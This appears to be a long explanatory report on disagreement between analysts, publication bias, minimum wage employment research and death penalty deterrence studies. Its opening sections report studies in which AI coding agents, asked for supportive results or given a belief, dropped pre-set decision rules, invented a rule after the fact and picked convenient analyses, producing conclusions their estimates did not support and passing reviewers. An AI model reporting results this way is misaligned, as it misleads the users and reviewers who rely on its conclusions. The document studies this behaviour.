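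### AI agents as analysts

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, can now carry out this kind of study. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration question to Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5). Each agent did the task 20 times under each of three sets of instructions.

With neutral instructions, the agents did much as the human teams had. Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run and Codex about 18, and most of the estimates were not significant. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in two of its 20 runs and Codex in three.

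In another set of runs, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents they were social scientists who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favoured tougher immigration laws. The agents changed some of their methods, but the average estimate hardly moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 SD for both agents. Supportive verdicts rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex. Changes that small could easily be chance, although 20 runs are also too few to reliably detect a moderate real effect.

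The last set of instructions was for the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90% (18 of 20), while the number of Codex runs that did so rose only from three to five. Claude Code's estimates changed far less than its conclusions. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%, a difference within the margin of error.

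The verdicts could change so much because Claude Code became less likely to set a rule in advance for reaching them. Under neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans included such a rule, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. When asked for supportive results, it included one in only eight plans, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule ended in support. In one run it introduced a new rule afterwards, and declared support because 16 of 18 estimates were in the expected direction. A user who read only the written conclusion would have been misled, but could have seen the problem in the table of estimates.

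Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found older models similarly pliable on three other datasets, including one on whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. Results varied widely even though the agents were told exactly which quantity to estimate, which removes much of the ambiguity that Engzell criticised. Even among the runs that an AI auditor had approved, moving from a sceptical prompt to one that openly encouraged a search for support for the hypothesis raised the share of supportive verdicts by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The auditor and some basic checks had rejected a third of all runs, and over half of those with prompts that asked for support.

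### Why a stated belief moved some agents and not others

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) reported what looks like the opposite result in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, a month after Alizadeh and colleagues' paper. They also gave agents a belief about immigration and told them to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for any particular finding. Agents with a pro-immigration belief reported effects 0.020 higher on average than agents with an anti-immigration belief. Miao and colleagues put the gap among human teams at 0.028, so the agents' gap was 72% as large.

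The two studies differ in what the agents had to do and in what the researchers measured:

| | Alizadeh and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) |
| Comparison | Anti-immigration belief against no belief | Anti-immigration belief against pro-immigration belief |
| Search | As many analyses as the agent wanted, after writing a plan | Ten rounds of ten analyses, with earlier results in view |
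| Result that counted | Average of all estimates in a run | One analysis that the agent picked out of 100 |

Trying repeated analyses and then choosing one to report probably explains most of the conflict. Miao and colleagues logged every analysis, so they could see when the gap appeared. It was close to zero in the first round, which agrees with Alizadeh and colleagues. It widened as the agents saw results and decided what to try next, and widened again when they chose which analysis to report. In one case, two agents got nearly the same negative estimate from a simple analysis and responded in different ways, either of which would look reasonable in a finished paper. The anti-immigration agent took the estimate as evidence for the hypothesis, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and adjusted for them.

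We can estimate how far apart two agents could end up if each chose one estimate from 100. Miao and colleagues found that the middle 95% of acceptable estimates spanned 0.040, which implies an SD of about 0.010 if the estimates follow a bell curve. In 100 independent draws from a bell curve, the highest and lowest each lie about 2.5 SD from the average. If one agent always picked the highest estimate and the other always picked the lowest, they would therefore differ by about 0.05. The observed gap of 0.020 is about 40% of that, so the agents were far from picking the most extreme result every time. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged each run's estimates, so their study left out this step of choosing one.

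Comparing opposite beliefs also gives a bigger contrast than comparing a belief with no belief. Differences between the AI models could matter too, but Miao and colleagues saw a similar gap when they switched to Codex with GPT-5.4. Running the same agent under both designs would test this directly, but nobody has done so yet.

The 72% figure needs some care because Miao and colleagues sorted the human teams by whether they believed the hypothesis, and labelled the believers anti-immigration. Someone can welcome immigration and still expect it to weaken the welfare state, so their gap is between teams with different factual beliefs. It isn't comparable with the 0.085 gap that Borjas and Breznau found between teams with different policy views. The gap in statistical significance between the two camps was also about nine times as large among the agents as among the people.

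When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years to remove any real link, a gap of 0.008 remained, so searching through noise can produce part of the effect. Reviewers did not catch this searching because they looked at each analysis on its own, and a single sound analysis does not show how many others the agent tried first. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the agents' reports across four research questions. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics checked 40 of the reports, and a majority passed 78% of those.

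### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number that would reveal this kind of selection. A P value measures how unusual a result would be if researchers drew new data and repeated the same analysis. The m-value (for "multiverse") keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. It measures how extreme a reported result is among all the results that acceptable analyses of the same data could have given. If *t* is the reported result and *T* is the result of an acceptable analysis picked at random, then

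m = 2 × the smaller of P(*T* ≤ *t*) and P(*T* ≥ *t*)

Suppose agents run 1,000 acceptable analyses of the immigration data, and a published paper reports an effect of −0.03. If 12 estimates are −0.03 or lower and 988 are higher, the smaller share is 0.012. The m-value is twice that, 0.024, so the paper's result is among the most extreme 2.4%. If a paper instead reports −0.002, with 480 estimates at or below that and 520 above, the m-value is 0.96 and the result is typical.

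To apply this to the human teams, Miao and colleagues spent about $100 building a set of 4,392 acceptable analyses from agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration or no stated beliefs. They ranked the results by how many standard errors each estimate was from zero. One human estimate was 12.2 standard errors below zero, so its P value was almost zero, but its m-value was 0.03. Of all the human analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they were drawn at random from the agents' analyses. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human analyses and 17% of the agents' had an m-value below 0.05.

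Miao and colleagues read this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also mean that people and agents use different methods. About a fifth of the human analyses used families of methods that the agents never tried. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that their agents rarely or never used a technique for grouping data by country and year, which a quarter of the human teams had used. A low m-value shows that a result is unusual, but an unusual result may come from the best analysis in the set. Most analysts may also make the same mistake, so a high m-value doesn't show that a result is true. The measure is most useful as a warning. When a striking claim has a low m-value, a model should check what justifies that analysis before repeating the claim.

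### Adding disagreement between analysts to a standard error

A published standard error covers only sampling uncertainty. It says nothing about how far the estimate would have moved if another competent team had analysed the same data. Someone reading a single paper faces both kinds of uncertainty, and if they are unrelated, their variances add:

total variance = sampling variance + variance between analysts

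The total standard error combines the published standard error, *s*, with the standard deviation of the estimates across analysts, *d*. Variances add, so the total is √(*s*² + *d*²).

A typical paper from Task 1 of the DACA study would have the median estimate, 3.0 percentage points, and the median standard error, 0.7. The middle half of the teams' estimates spanned 3.7 points. If the estimates follow a bell curve, their standard deviation *d* is that width divided by 1.35, or about 2.7. The total standard error is then √(0.7² + 2.7²), or about 2.8.

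| | Task 1 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate (percentage points) | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Published standard error, *s* | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Spread between analysts, *d* | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Total standard error | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 95% interval from *s* alone | 1.6 to 4.4 | 1.5 to 8.5 |
| 95% interval from the total | −2.5 to 8.5 | −0.3 to 10.3 |

A model that relied on the published standard error in the Task 1 paper would be almost certain that DACA raised full-time work. If it used the total standard error instead, and had no other evidence, it should put the probability at about 86%. The analysts agreed more in Task 3, but the total standard error hardly fell because the smaller sample made each estimate less precise.

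Collecting more data shrinks the sampling error *s* but not the spread between analysts *d*. The published interval is therefore most misleading for studies of huge datasets, where the analyst's choices account for nearly all the uncertainty. In the immigration data, the middle 95% of the agents' estimates was nearly three times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so an interval combining the two is about three times the published width. For the DACA study, the combined interval is about 4 times the published width in Task 1 and 1.5 times in Task 3. A model that has one observational paper and no many-analysts study of the question could reasonably make the interval about twice as wide, though two datasets are too few to establish a general rule.

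The adjustment applies to a single paper. If 145 teams analyse the same data and a model uses their average, most of the disagreement cancels out and *d* shrinks to about a twelfth of its size. The sampling error remains, because every team used the same survey, and so does any mistake the teams share.

### When the added variance misleads

The formula treats every analysis as an equally good attempt at the same question. When some are plainly worse, *d* includes their errors as well as real uncertainty. In Task 3 of the DACA study, one team reported that the programme lowered full-time work by 81 percentage points, and another that it raised it by 65. Neither is believable for a programme of this kind. These two of the 145 results account for about three-quarters of the variance between teams. If the example above used the full standard deviation of 10.1 points instead of the middle half,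 the interval for the Task 3 paper would run from −15 to 25. The model would then conclude that economists know nothing about DACA, even though half of the estimates were between 3.1 and 5.8.

A model should therefore leave out analyses with clear errors, such as coding the wrong group as veterans, or use a measure of spread that ignores the extremes, but it shouldn't go much further. When human reviewers in the study by Miao and colleagues judged whether analyses had a major flaw, they agreed only modestly (0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If experts can't agree on which analyses are bad, a model that drops the ones it dislikes will mostly remove honest disagreement. It should also decide what to exclude before looking at the results, or it will make the same kind of selection as the agents that picked one analysis in 100.

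Mixing different questions also inflates *d*. A user who asks how a rise in the flow of immigrants affects support for public pensions needs the spread among analyses of that pair of measures. Some noise is probably also counted twice, because teams that use small or unusual samples will differ by chance alone, and their standard errors already include that noise. Huntington-Klein and Portner warn for a related reason against judging analyst uncertainty by its ratio to the standard error, since the ratio fell across their tasks partly because the samples got smaller.

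A model should sometimes respond to poor analyses by moving its estimate rather than just widening its interval. Most teams in Task 2 misapplied the definition of the treated group, and the median estimate was 3.2 points. A model that knew which teams had followed the definition should centre its answer on that minority's results, which were closer to 5.

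## The minimum wage, jobs and publication bias

Economists have argued for more than 30 years about whether minimum wages reduce employment, often while analysing the same American data. Theory doesn't settle the question. If employers compete hard for workers, a higher wage floor makes labour more expensive and they hire fewer people. If employers have the power to hold wages down, which economists call monopsony, some will leave jobs unfilled rather than raise everyone's pay, and a higher floor can lead them to fill those jobs. An AI model answering a question about the minimum wage therefore has to rely on evidence about the size of the effect, and to allow for disagreement between analysts and for studies that were never published in journals.

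### What an elasticity means for 100 workers

The same rise in the minimum wage can affect half the staff in one industry and hardly anyone in another, so the number of jobs lost means little without the pay gained. Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, compare studies by dividing one by the other:

own-wage elasticity = % change in a group's employment ÷ % change in its average wage

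Suppose the minimum wage goes up, and average pay rises by 5% in restaurants and 1% in shops. Restaurants lose 1% of their jobs and shops lose 0.2%. The percentage job loss is five times as large in restaurants, but the own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in average pay, is −0.2 in both.

Now take 100 low-paid workers whose average pay rises by 10%:

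| Own-wage elasticity | Jobs lost | Change in the group's total earnings |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 | +8.9% |
| −0.5 | 5 | +4.5% |
| −1 | 10 | −1% |

At an elasticity of −0.1, the group as a whole keeps nearly all of the pay rise. At −0.5 it keeps about half, and at −1 the lost jobs cancel the gain. A lost job needn't mean a dismissal, since employers may hire fewer people than they otherwise would. These calculations leave out any cut in hours. Dube and Zipperer call an elasticity small if it is less negative than −0.4 and large if it is more negative than −0.8, and they admit that these labels are partly subjective.

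### From New Jersey to the county line

In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed about 400 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the rise, and published the results in 1994. Average staffing, counted in full-time jobs, rose by 0.6 per restaurant in New Jersey and fell by 2.2 in Pennsylvania. Subtracting one change from the other gave New Jersey a relative gain of about 2.8 jobs per restaurant, with a standard error of about 1.4. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that staffing would have changed by the same amount in both states if New Jersey had not raised its minimum wage. Most of the apparent gain came from the fall in Pennsylvania, so the result depends heavily on that assumption.

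In 2000, David Neumark and William Wascher responded with payroll records from fast-food restaurants in the two states, which showed that employment fell by about 4% in New Jersey relative to Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger then used government payroll data and found little or no effect. Better data could correct errors in the survey, but the comparison still had only one state on each side, so anything else that happened to Pennsylvania's restaurants in 1992 would look like an effect of New Jersey's law.

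Later studies used many states and many rises, and economists began to argue about which places to compare, because states that raise their minimum wages differ from those that don't. Allegretto, Dube and colleagues (2016), in *Credible Research Designs for Minimum Wage Studies*, argued that the job losses other economists had found among teenagers mostly continued trends that began before the rises. Once they allowed for those trends, they found an effect close to zero. Neumark and Wascher replied that economists had not settled how to account for trends, and that there was evidence against comparing nearby places.

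In 2010 Arindrajit Dube, William Lester and Michael Reich compared restaurants in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders, and detected no job losses from higher minimum wages. This design is attractive because neighbouring counties usually share a local economy, but they can belong to different labour markets. Jha, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2023), in *What’s Across the Border?*, replaced the county pairs with commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, and found job losses. Dube, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Restaurant Employment, Minimum Wages, and Border Discontinuities*, defended the county pairs.

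The studies on both sides of this exchange cover restaurants, which employ only some low-paid workers. In *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs*, Cengiz, Dube and colleagues counted low-paid jobs in every industry after 138 state rises between 1979 and 2016. When a state raises its minimum to $10, jobs paying $9 should disappear, and if employers keep the workers, a similar number of extra jobs should appear at $10 or slightly more. They found that the extra jobs almost exactly replaced the missing ones over the next five years. This is probably the best evidence that past rises eliminated few jobs, because it covers nearly everyone the policy affects and shows directly that wages rose.

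### One dataset and two answers

Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, took the data and the same 138 rises and changed a few choices. Starting from a version of the Cengiz design that compares each rise only with states that had not recently changed their own minimum wages, they extended the count to jobs at every wage level:

| Choice | Change in total employment | Standard error |
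|---|---|---|
| Jobs per current resident, large states count for more | −0.13% | 0.39 |
| Jobs per resident with population held fixed, large states count for more | −0.61% | 0.28 |
| Population held fixed, every state counts equally | −1.32% | 0.38 |

The first change matters because population tended to fall after the rises. If a state loses 1% of its jobs and 1% of its residents, jobs per resident stay the same. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez argue that dividing by current population therefore hides job losses. Their critics can answer that people leave a state for many reasons, such as the cost of housing, and that restaurant jobs decline when they do. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026) asks whether a minimum wage would make so many people move, and reports the economist Jonathan Roth's suggestion that employment may have been falling more before the rises than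 the charts imply. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez did find such a decline in some versions of their analysis. They traced it to states that raised their minimum wage several times in a few years. When they kept only rises at least five years apart, the decline disappeared and the estimated losses grew.

The kinds of jobs lost are another reason for doubt. In the version with the largest loss in the table, almost two-thirds of the loss was in jobs paying at least $5 an hour more than the new minimum. A higher minimum wage could cause some of this by closing businesses that also employ better-paid workers, but we would also expect this pattern if these states were growing more slowly for some other reason.

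The restaurant results are harder to dismiss. All 18 of their main estimates were negative and statistically significant, with employment falling by 0.9% to 2.0% and own-wage elasticities from −0.57 to −1.44. Even at the elasticity closest to zero, which divides by current population as Cengiz and colleagues did, job losses would cancel more than half of the pay gain. But that estimate has a standard error of 0.28, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to −1.12.

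Dube finds almost no job loss in more recent data. *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade* compares the 30 states that have raised their minimum wages since 2013 with the 20 that stayed at the federal $7.25. By 2023–2025, restaurant pay had risen by 7.7% more in the first group, and restaurant jobs per resident by 0.3% more. Comparing pairs of neighbouring counties, Dube finds a 4.2% gain in pay and a 0.5% loss of jobs, so the elasticity of jobs with respect to pay is −0.12.

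These estimates also use current population, so Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's objection applies to them. The average effects are small, but the estimates are imprecise. The county comparison has a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points on jobs, so it is consistent with a job loss of as much as 3.7%. With pay up 4.2%, that loss would mean an elasticity of −0.88. The comparison of all 30 states is more precise. If its assumptions hold, an elasticity worse than about −0.4 is unlikely.

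### California's 20-dollar wage

Most American minimum wage increases have been gradual, but in April 2024 California raised the minimum for workers at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 in one step. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California’s $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, puts the new minimum at roughly 77% of the state's median hourly wage and estimates that fast-food pay rose by about 7%.

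Clemens, Edwards and Meer (2025), in *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?*, first estimated a loss of about 18,000 jobs. In a revision, *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, the team added a second source of government data and a second year. Dividing their job losses by Dube's 7% puts both sides on one scale:

| Estimate | Change in jobs | Own-wage elasticity |
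|---|---|---|
| Clemens and colleagues, one year, first dataset | −3% | −0.43 |
| Clemens and colleagues, one year, second dataset | −1.5% | −0.21 |
| Clemens and colleagues, two years, both datasets | about −3.5% | −0.50 |
| Dube, ordinary comparison | −1.3% | −0.19 |
| Dube, comparison states reweighted to match California's earlier path | −0.3% | −0.04 |

The two sides' estimates are closer than their conclusions suggest. On these figures, 100 fast-food jobs became somewhere between 96 and just under 100. Dube's 32 versions ranged from −0.29 to +0.26, so even the most negative was less negative than the two-year figure from Clemens and colleagues. Dube also found that workers left their jobs much less often after the rise, as the monopsony theory predicts.

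Price changes offer a partial check on the estimated job losses. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues found in *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* that restaurant prices in four Californian cities rose by 3.3% to 3.6% relative to 17 cities elsewhere. They also calculated that people would buy about 4% less fast food at the higher prices. Marginal Revolution's *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026) notes that this is close to the loss of jobs. The match makes a loss of that size more believable, but the 4% figure depends on an estimate of price sensitivity from other research, and a restaurant can sell slightly less without cutting staff in proportion.

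Marginal Revolution also argues that large rises reduce employment even if employers can absorb small ones. *The Heterogeneous Effects of Large and Small Minimum Wage Changes*, by Jeffrey Clemens and Michael Strain, found that large rises reduced working hours and small ones had no detectable effect, with a similar pattern for employment. Clemens and Strain committed to their analysis plan in advance, which limited their freedom to pick a convenient result. Dube, however, looked separately at the third of states with the highest minimum wages and saw no sign of greater job losses in restaurants. No state in that group had a minimum wage as high relative to local wages as California's fast-food minimum, so both findings could be right.

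### Why small studies report large effects

As with the studies in SCORE, published effects will be too large on average if authors and journals favour significant results. The exaggeration is worst in small studies. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and small studies have large standard errors, so only their large estimates are significant.

Suppose that a 10% rise in the minimum wage reduces teenage employment by 0.5%, which makes the elasticity with respect to the minimum wage itself −0.05. (Most older studies used this measure and not the own-wage elasticity.) Suppose also that journals print only significant job losses:

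| Standard error | Estimate needed for publication | Chance of getting one | Average published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.04 | 71% | −0.06 |
| 0.05 | −0.10 | 17% | −0.12 |
| 0.10 | −0.20 | 7% | −0.24 |

Each of these studies is honest and unbiased when its authors run it, but selective publication alone makes the least precise ones overstate the effect almost fivefold. The third column shows each study's statistical power. The lower the power, the more the published results exaggerate the effect.

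John Ioannidis, Tom Stanley and Chris Doucouliagos looked for this pattern in about 64,000 estimates from 159 areas of economics in *The Power of Bias in Economics Research* (2017). They estimated the true effect in each area with an average weighted towards the more precise estimates, then identified the studies that had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The median chance, or statistical power, was 18% or less. Averages of only the adequately powered studies implied that reported effects were exaggerated in nearly 80% of the areas, typically by a factor of two, and by a factor of four or more in a third of them.

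The method is hard to use when the true effect is close to zero, as it may be for minimum wages. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a study needs a standard error no bigger than the size of the effect divided by 2.8. For an elasticity of −0.05, that limit is 0.018, and even the most precise study in the table above has a larger standard error. If the true effect were −0.01, hardly any study could meet the limit.

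### Funnel plots and corrections

A funnel plot is a scatter diagram that shows where studies are missing, with each study's estimate on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Precise studies should cluster near the true effect at the top, and imprecise ones should spread out evenly to either side below, forming an upside-down funnel. If journals have rejected small studies that found no effect or a gain in jobs, one side of the funnel will have fewer studies.

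Doucouliagos and Stanley (2009), in *Publication Selection Bias in Minimum‐Wage Research*, plotted nearly 1,500 estimates from 64 American studies. The most precise estimates were close to zero, and the rest spread much further towards job losses than towards gains. They estimated that publication bias was slightly larger than the average reported effect, and found little or no evidence of job losses after correcting for it.

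Their correction treats the lopsidedness as a slope. The analyst fits a line to all the studies:

estimate = *a* + *b* × standard error

The slope *b* measures how much more negative the estimates become as studies get less precise. The intercept *a* is the estimate the line predicts for a perfectly precise study, one with a standard error of zero, and serves as the corrected effect.

The three average estimates in the table above show how this can fail. When the precise studies get more weight, the best line through the three estimates has an intercept of about −0.015, although the true effect is −0.05, so the straight line has removed most of a real effect along with the bias. A common alternative replaces the standard error with its square, and on the same numbers it gives −0.054, which is close to the true effect. But if the true effect had been zero, the squared version would have given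 −0.04, while the straight line would have correctly given zero. The analyst therefore needs some idea of the true effect to choose between the corrections. Some of what Doucouliagos and Stanley removed may have been a real effect, although their conclusion that the average was too negative still seems sound.

In *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (2019), Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy estimate how likely each kind of result is to be published, rather than fitting a line. Suppose a literature contains 60 significant estimates and 20 insignificant ones, and that insignificant results are only a quarter as likely to be published. Those 20 then represent 80 that researchers produced, so the share of significant results falls from 75% of published estimates to 43% of all estimates produced. The method uses the same publication chances to adjust each estimate and its confidence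 interval.

Andrews and Kasy give two ways to estimate how likely different results are to be published. One compares original studies with replications that were certain to be published whatever they found, like the SCORE replications described earlier. The other uses only the published studies. If precise and imprecise studies measure the same range of true effects, the imprecise results should look like the precise ones with more random error added, and any gap in the expected spread shows which results are missing. They applied the second method to minimum wage studies, and Dube and Zipperer cite the result as evidence of some publication bias.

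Both the line and the selection model assume that a study's precision is unrelated to the size of the effect it measures. That assumption may not hold in minimum wage research. Surveys contain few teenagers, so estimates for them are imprecise. The effect on teenagers should also be larger, because a larger share of them earn the minimum. The funnel would then be lopsided even if journals published every result. Dube and Zipperer add that more careful designs often use less of the data, which makes their estimates less precise but also less biased. A correction that relies on precision would give such studies too little weight.

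Results can also go unreported within a published study. An economist who tries 20 analyses and reports only the one that just reaches significance leaves no unpublished study behind, so a method that counts missing studies will misjudge the bias. Correcting for missing results doesn't help if the precise studies share a mistake, such as a poor choice of comparison states.

### Two reviews of one literature

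In *Myth or measurement*, Neumark and Shirley (2022) point out that economists disagree about what the research says as well as about the minimum wage itself. Their review found that a clear majority of estimates were negative, with stronger evidence of job losses for teenagers and less educated workers. Dube and Zipperer reviewed much of the same research and concluded that the effect on jobs was fairly modest. Across the 72 published studies they covered, the median own-wage elasticity was −0.13, and 71% of the studies fell in their range for small losses or gains.

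Dube and Zipperer compared the two collections of American studies entry by entry. The two teams of reviewers agreed on the sign of the effect in 33 of the 36 studies that appeared in both collections. The reviews differed because the teams included different studies.

| Studies | Number | Share that found more jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All in Neumark and Shirley | 69 | 28% |
| All in Dube and Zipperer | 56 | 41% |
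| Only in Neumark and Shirley | 33 | 15% |
| Only in Dube and Zipperer | 20 | 50% |

Of the 33 studies that Dube and Zipperer left out, 31 had no usable estimate of the effect on wages. They require a study to show a significant rise in pay, because a minimum wage that changes nobody's pay can't have reduced employment. The rule is sensible, but it favors studies that happen to overestimate the pay rise, and dividing the change in employment by too large a pay rise brings the elasticity closer to zero. Some of the excluded studies may also have found real job losses but had no data on pay. Of the 20 studies missing from Neumark and Shirley, 12 came out in 2021 or later, probably too late for them to include.

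The reviews also measure different things. Neumark and Shirley count how many estimates are negative, while Dube and Zipperer report the median elasticity, which shows how large the job losses are. In the 36 studies that both reviews cover, nearly two-thirds of the estimates were negative and the median elasticity was −0.20, so the estimates can accurately be described as mostly negative and the effect as small.

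The median estimate also depends on which workers are studied and when the studies were published. Dube and Zipperer's median was 0.02 for studies of broad groups of low-paid workers and −0.17 for narrower groups such as teenagers. By publication date, it was −0.45 for studies from 2000 to 2009 and zero for those since 2020. Dube and Zipperer think the newer studies deserve more weight because methods have improved. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez accept the newer methods but find job losses with them, so better methods may not explain the shift towards zero. Journals' preferences may also have changed, since a finding of no job losses was surprising in 1994 and no longer is. Dube and Zipperer don't correct for publication bias, so their median could be too high or too low.

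### Official ranges and economists' polls

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of bills for the US Congress, still has to give a number. In 2019 it estimated the effects of raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour by 2025. Its median estimate was a loss of 1.3 million jobs, with a two-thirds chance that the loss would be between about zero and 3.7 million. For a $12 minimum, the median was 0.3 million and the range was about zero to 0.8 million. The CBO stated its uncertainty well, because it gave a probability for each range and a wider range for the larger increase. A newspaper reader who saw only "1.3 million jobs" would not have known that the likely range included almost no loss.

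Polls of economists record disagreement less precisely. In 2013 the University of Chicago's panel of leading economists considered whether a $9 federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. About a third agreed, about a third disagreed, and roughly a quarter were uncertain. Brannon reports in *Research on the Minimum Wage and Employment* that when the panel considered a $15 minimum in 2015, a quarter denied that it would reduce jobs and another 40% called the effect uncertain. But the panel was responding to the statement that employment among low-wage workers would be "substantially lower", so an economist who expected modest losses could reasonably have disagreed.

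If 26% of economists agree that job losses will be substantial, the chance of substantial losses isn't necessarily 26%, since those who answer "uncertain" may put it anywhere from 20% to 80%. A poll is good evidence that a model would be wrong to present either answer as settled, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

### A spread for a moderate rise and for a large one

If a user asks what a higher minimum wage would do to jobs in their state, the answer depends on how high it would go. A moderate rise might bring the minimum to about half of the local median wage. In *These Republican-leaning states*, a separate comparison of five states that raised their minimum wages by ballot, Dube puts the middle of the current range for the 30 states with higher minimums at 52%. A large rise would bring the minimum closer to the level California set for fast food, which is 77% of the median.

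For the moderate rise, −0.2 is a reasonable centre. It is the median of the studies that both reviews accepted. Publication bias is a reason to move closer to zero, and the restaurant estimates of Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez are a reason to move further away. For the large rise, −0.35 lies between the ordinary estimate by Dube for California and the two-year estimate by Clemens and colleagues. The spread should be wider there, because one industry in one state supplies most of the evidence. The probabilities below are judgements that fit these centres:

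| Own-wage elasticity | Jobs per 100 if pay rises by 10% | Moderate rise | Large rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Some gained | 25% | 15% |
| 0 to −0.4 | Up to 4 lost | 50% | 40% |
| −0.4 to −1 | 4 to 10 lost | 20% | 35% |
| Below −1 | More than 10 lost | 5% | 10% |

"Studies show job losses" matches this table on the likely direction, at 75% for the moderate rise and 85% for the large one. But it leaves out that the losses are probably small, and that low-paid workers as a group would have a 90% to 95% chance of earning more in total. "Studies show no effect" is wrong to imply that failing to detect losses proves there are none, and it leaves out the one-in-four chance that even a moderate rise has an elasticity more negative than −0.4. The Economic Policy Institute's *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss* is more carefully worded and matches the published counts,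 but a reader could easily apply it to a rise much larger than those in most of the studies.

The user also needs to know how much pay would rise, because the elasticity alone doesn't give a number of jobs. If a moderate minimum-wage rise lifted low-paid workers' average pay by 4%, the central estimate would be a loss of 0.8 jobs per 100, and if a large one lifted it by 8%, the loss would be 2.8. A model could tell the user that a moderate rise would probably eliminate about one low-paid job in 100, possibly none, and would very likely raise low-paid workers' total earnings. For a large rise, it could say that the best guess is a loss of about three jobs in 100, that there is roughly a one-in-ten chance of losses big enough to cancel the gain in pay, and that few places have tried a rise of that size.

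## Capital punishment and hot spots policing

SCORE's combined replication rate for sociology and criminology, about half, is too coarse for a model answering questions about crime. Criminologists can test some policies by random assignment, but they can study others only by comparing places that made different choices. The evidence is very different for two well-known claims: that executions deter murder, and that crime falls when police concentrate on the few street corners and blocks where much of it happens.

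### Eighteen lives saved, or eighteen lost

Until the 1970s most research suggested that the death penalty deterred no more murders than life imprisonment. Baldus and Cole, in *A Comparison of the Work of Thorsten Sellin and Isaac Ehrlich*, name the criminologist Thorsten Sellin as the most prominent source of that view. The economist Isaac Ehrlich challenged it in *The Deterrent Effect of Capital Punishment* (1975), which used national figures from the 1930s to the 1960s to estimate that each additional execution may have prevented seven or eight murders. The American government's lawyer cited the estimate to the Supreme Court. In 1976 the Court allowed executions to resume after a four-year halt, though it said it had not relied on such evidence.

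Ehrlich's estimate depended on a few unusual years. Donohue and Wolfers (2006), in *Uses and Abuses of Empirical Evidence in the Death Penalty Debate*, report that Peter Passell and John Taylor reran his model on the years up to 1962 and found no deterrent effect. Executions died out after 1962 and murders rose, so anything else that raised murder rates in the 1960s would have looked like a result of ending executions. Such trends can be misleading. Murders in the United States rose sharply after the Supreme Court halted executions in 1972, but murders rose similarly in Canada, where the ruling did not apply.

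From about 2003 a new group of studies used panel data, which follow many states or counties over many years. Hashem Dezhbakhsh, Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd estimated that each execution saved 18 lives, after subtracting the life of the person executed. Shepherd told Congress in 2004 that there was "a very strong consensus" among economists, a claim that Donohue and Wolfers, in *Estimating the Impact of the Death Penalty on Murder*, quote and dispute. They had already obtained the data behind the 18 lives and changed one thing at a time:

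| Version of the analysis | Net lives saved per execution |
|---|---|
| As published | 18 |
| One measure of Republican voting instead of six | −18 |
| Texas left out | −42 |
| California left out | −29 |

Murder rates may affect executions as well as the other way round. To isolate the effect of executions on murder, Dezhbakhsh and colleagues used instrumental variables, which are factors that change the use of the death penalty but have no other connection with murder. They chose Republican voting, police payrolls, court spending and prison admissions. Their paper described a single measure of Republican voting, but their code had a separate one for each of six presidential elections. Donohue and Wolfers argue that nobody has a good reason to prefer either version, and that the choice determines whether executions appear to reduce or increase murders.

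The instruments are doubtful, since a state that elects tougher politicians may also lengthen prison sentences. Donohue and Wolfers tested the instruments on states in years with no death penalty, when the true effect of executions had to be zero. Five of the six versions of the analysis still produced estimates of between 71 and 164 lives saved per execution.

The published estimates also looked far more precise than they were. Every county in a state has the same execution policy, and one year is much like the next, so thousands of county records contain far fewer independent observations. Once Donohue and Wolfers allowed for this, the 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 18 lives saved per execution ran from 82 more murders to 119 lives saved. They also compared the main estimates from six studies and found that the least precise studies reported the largest effects, the same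 warning sign seen in funnel plots of minimum wage research.

Better statistics may not solve the problem, because executions are rare. In 2003 the United States had 16,503 homicides and 65 executions. If each execution had prevented five murders, that would have been 325 murders, about 2% of that year's homicides. Murder rates often change by more than that from one year to the next for other reasons.

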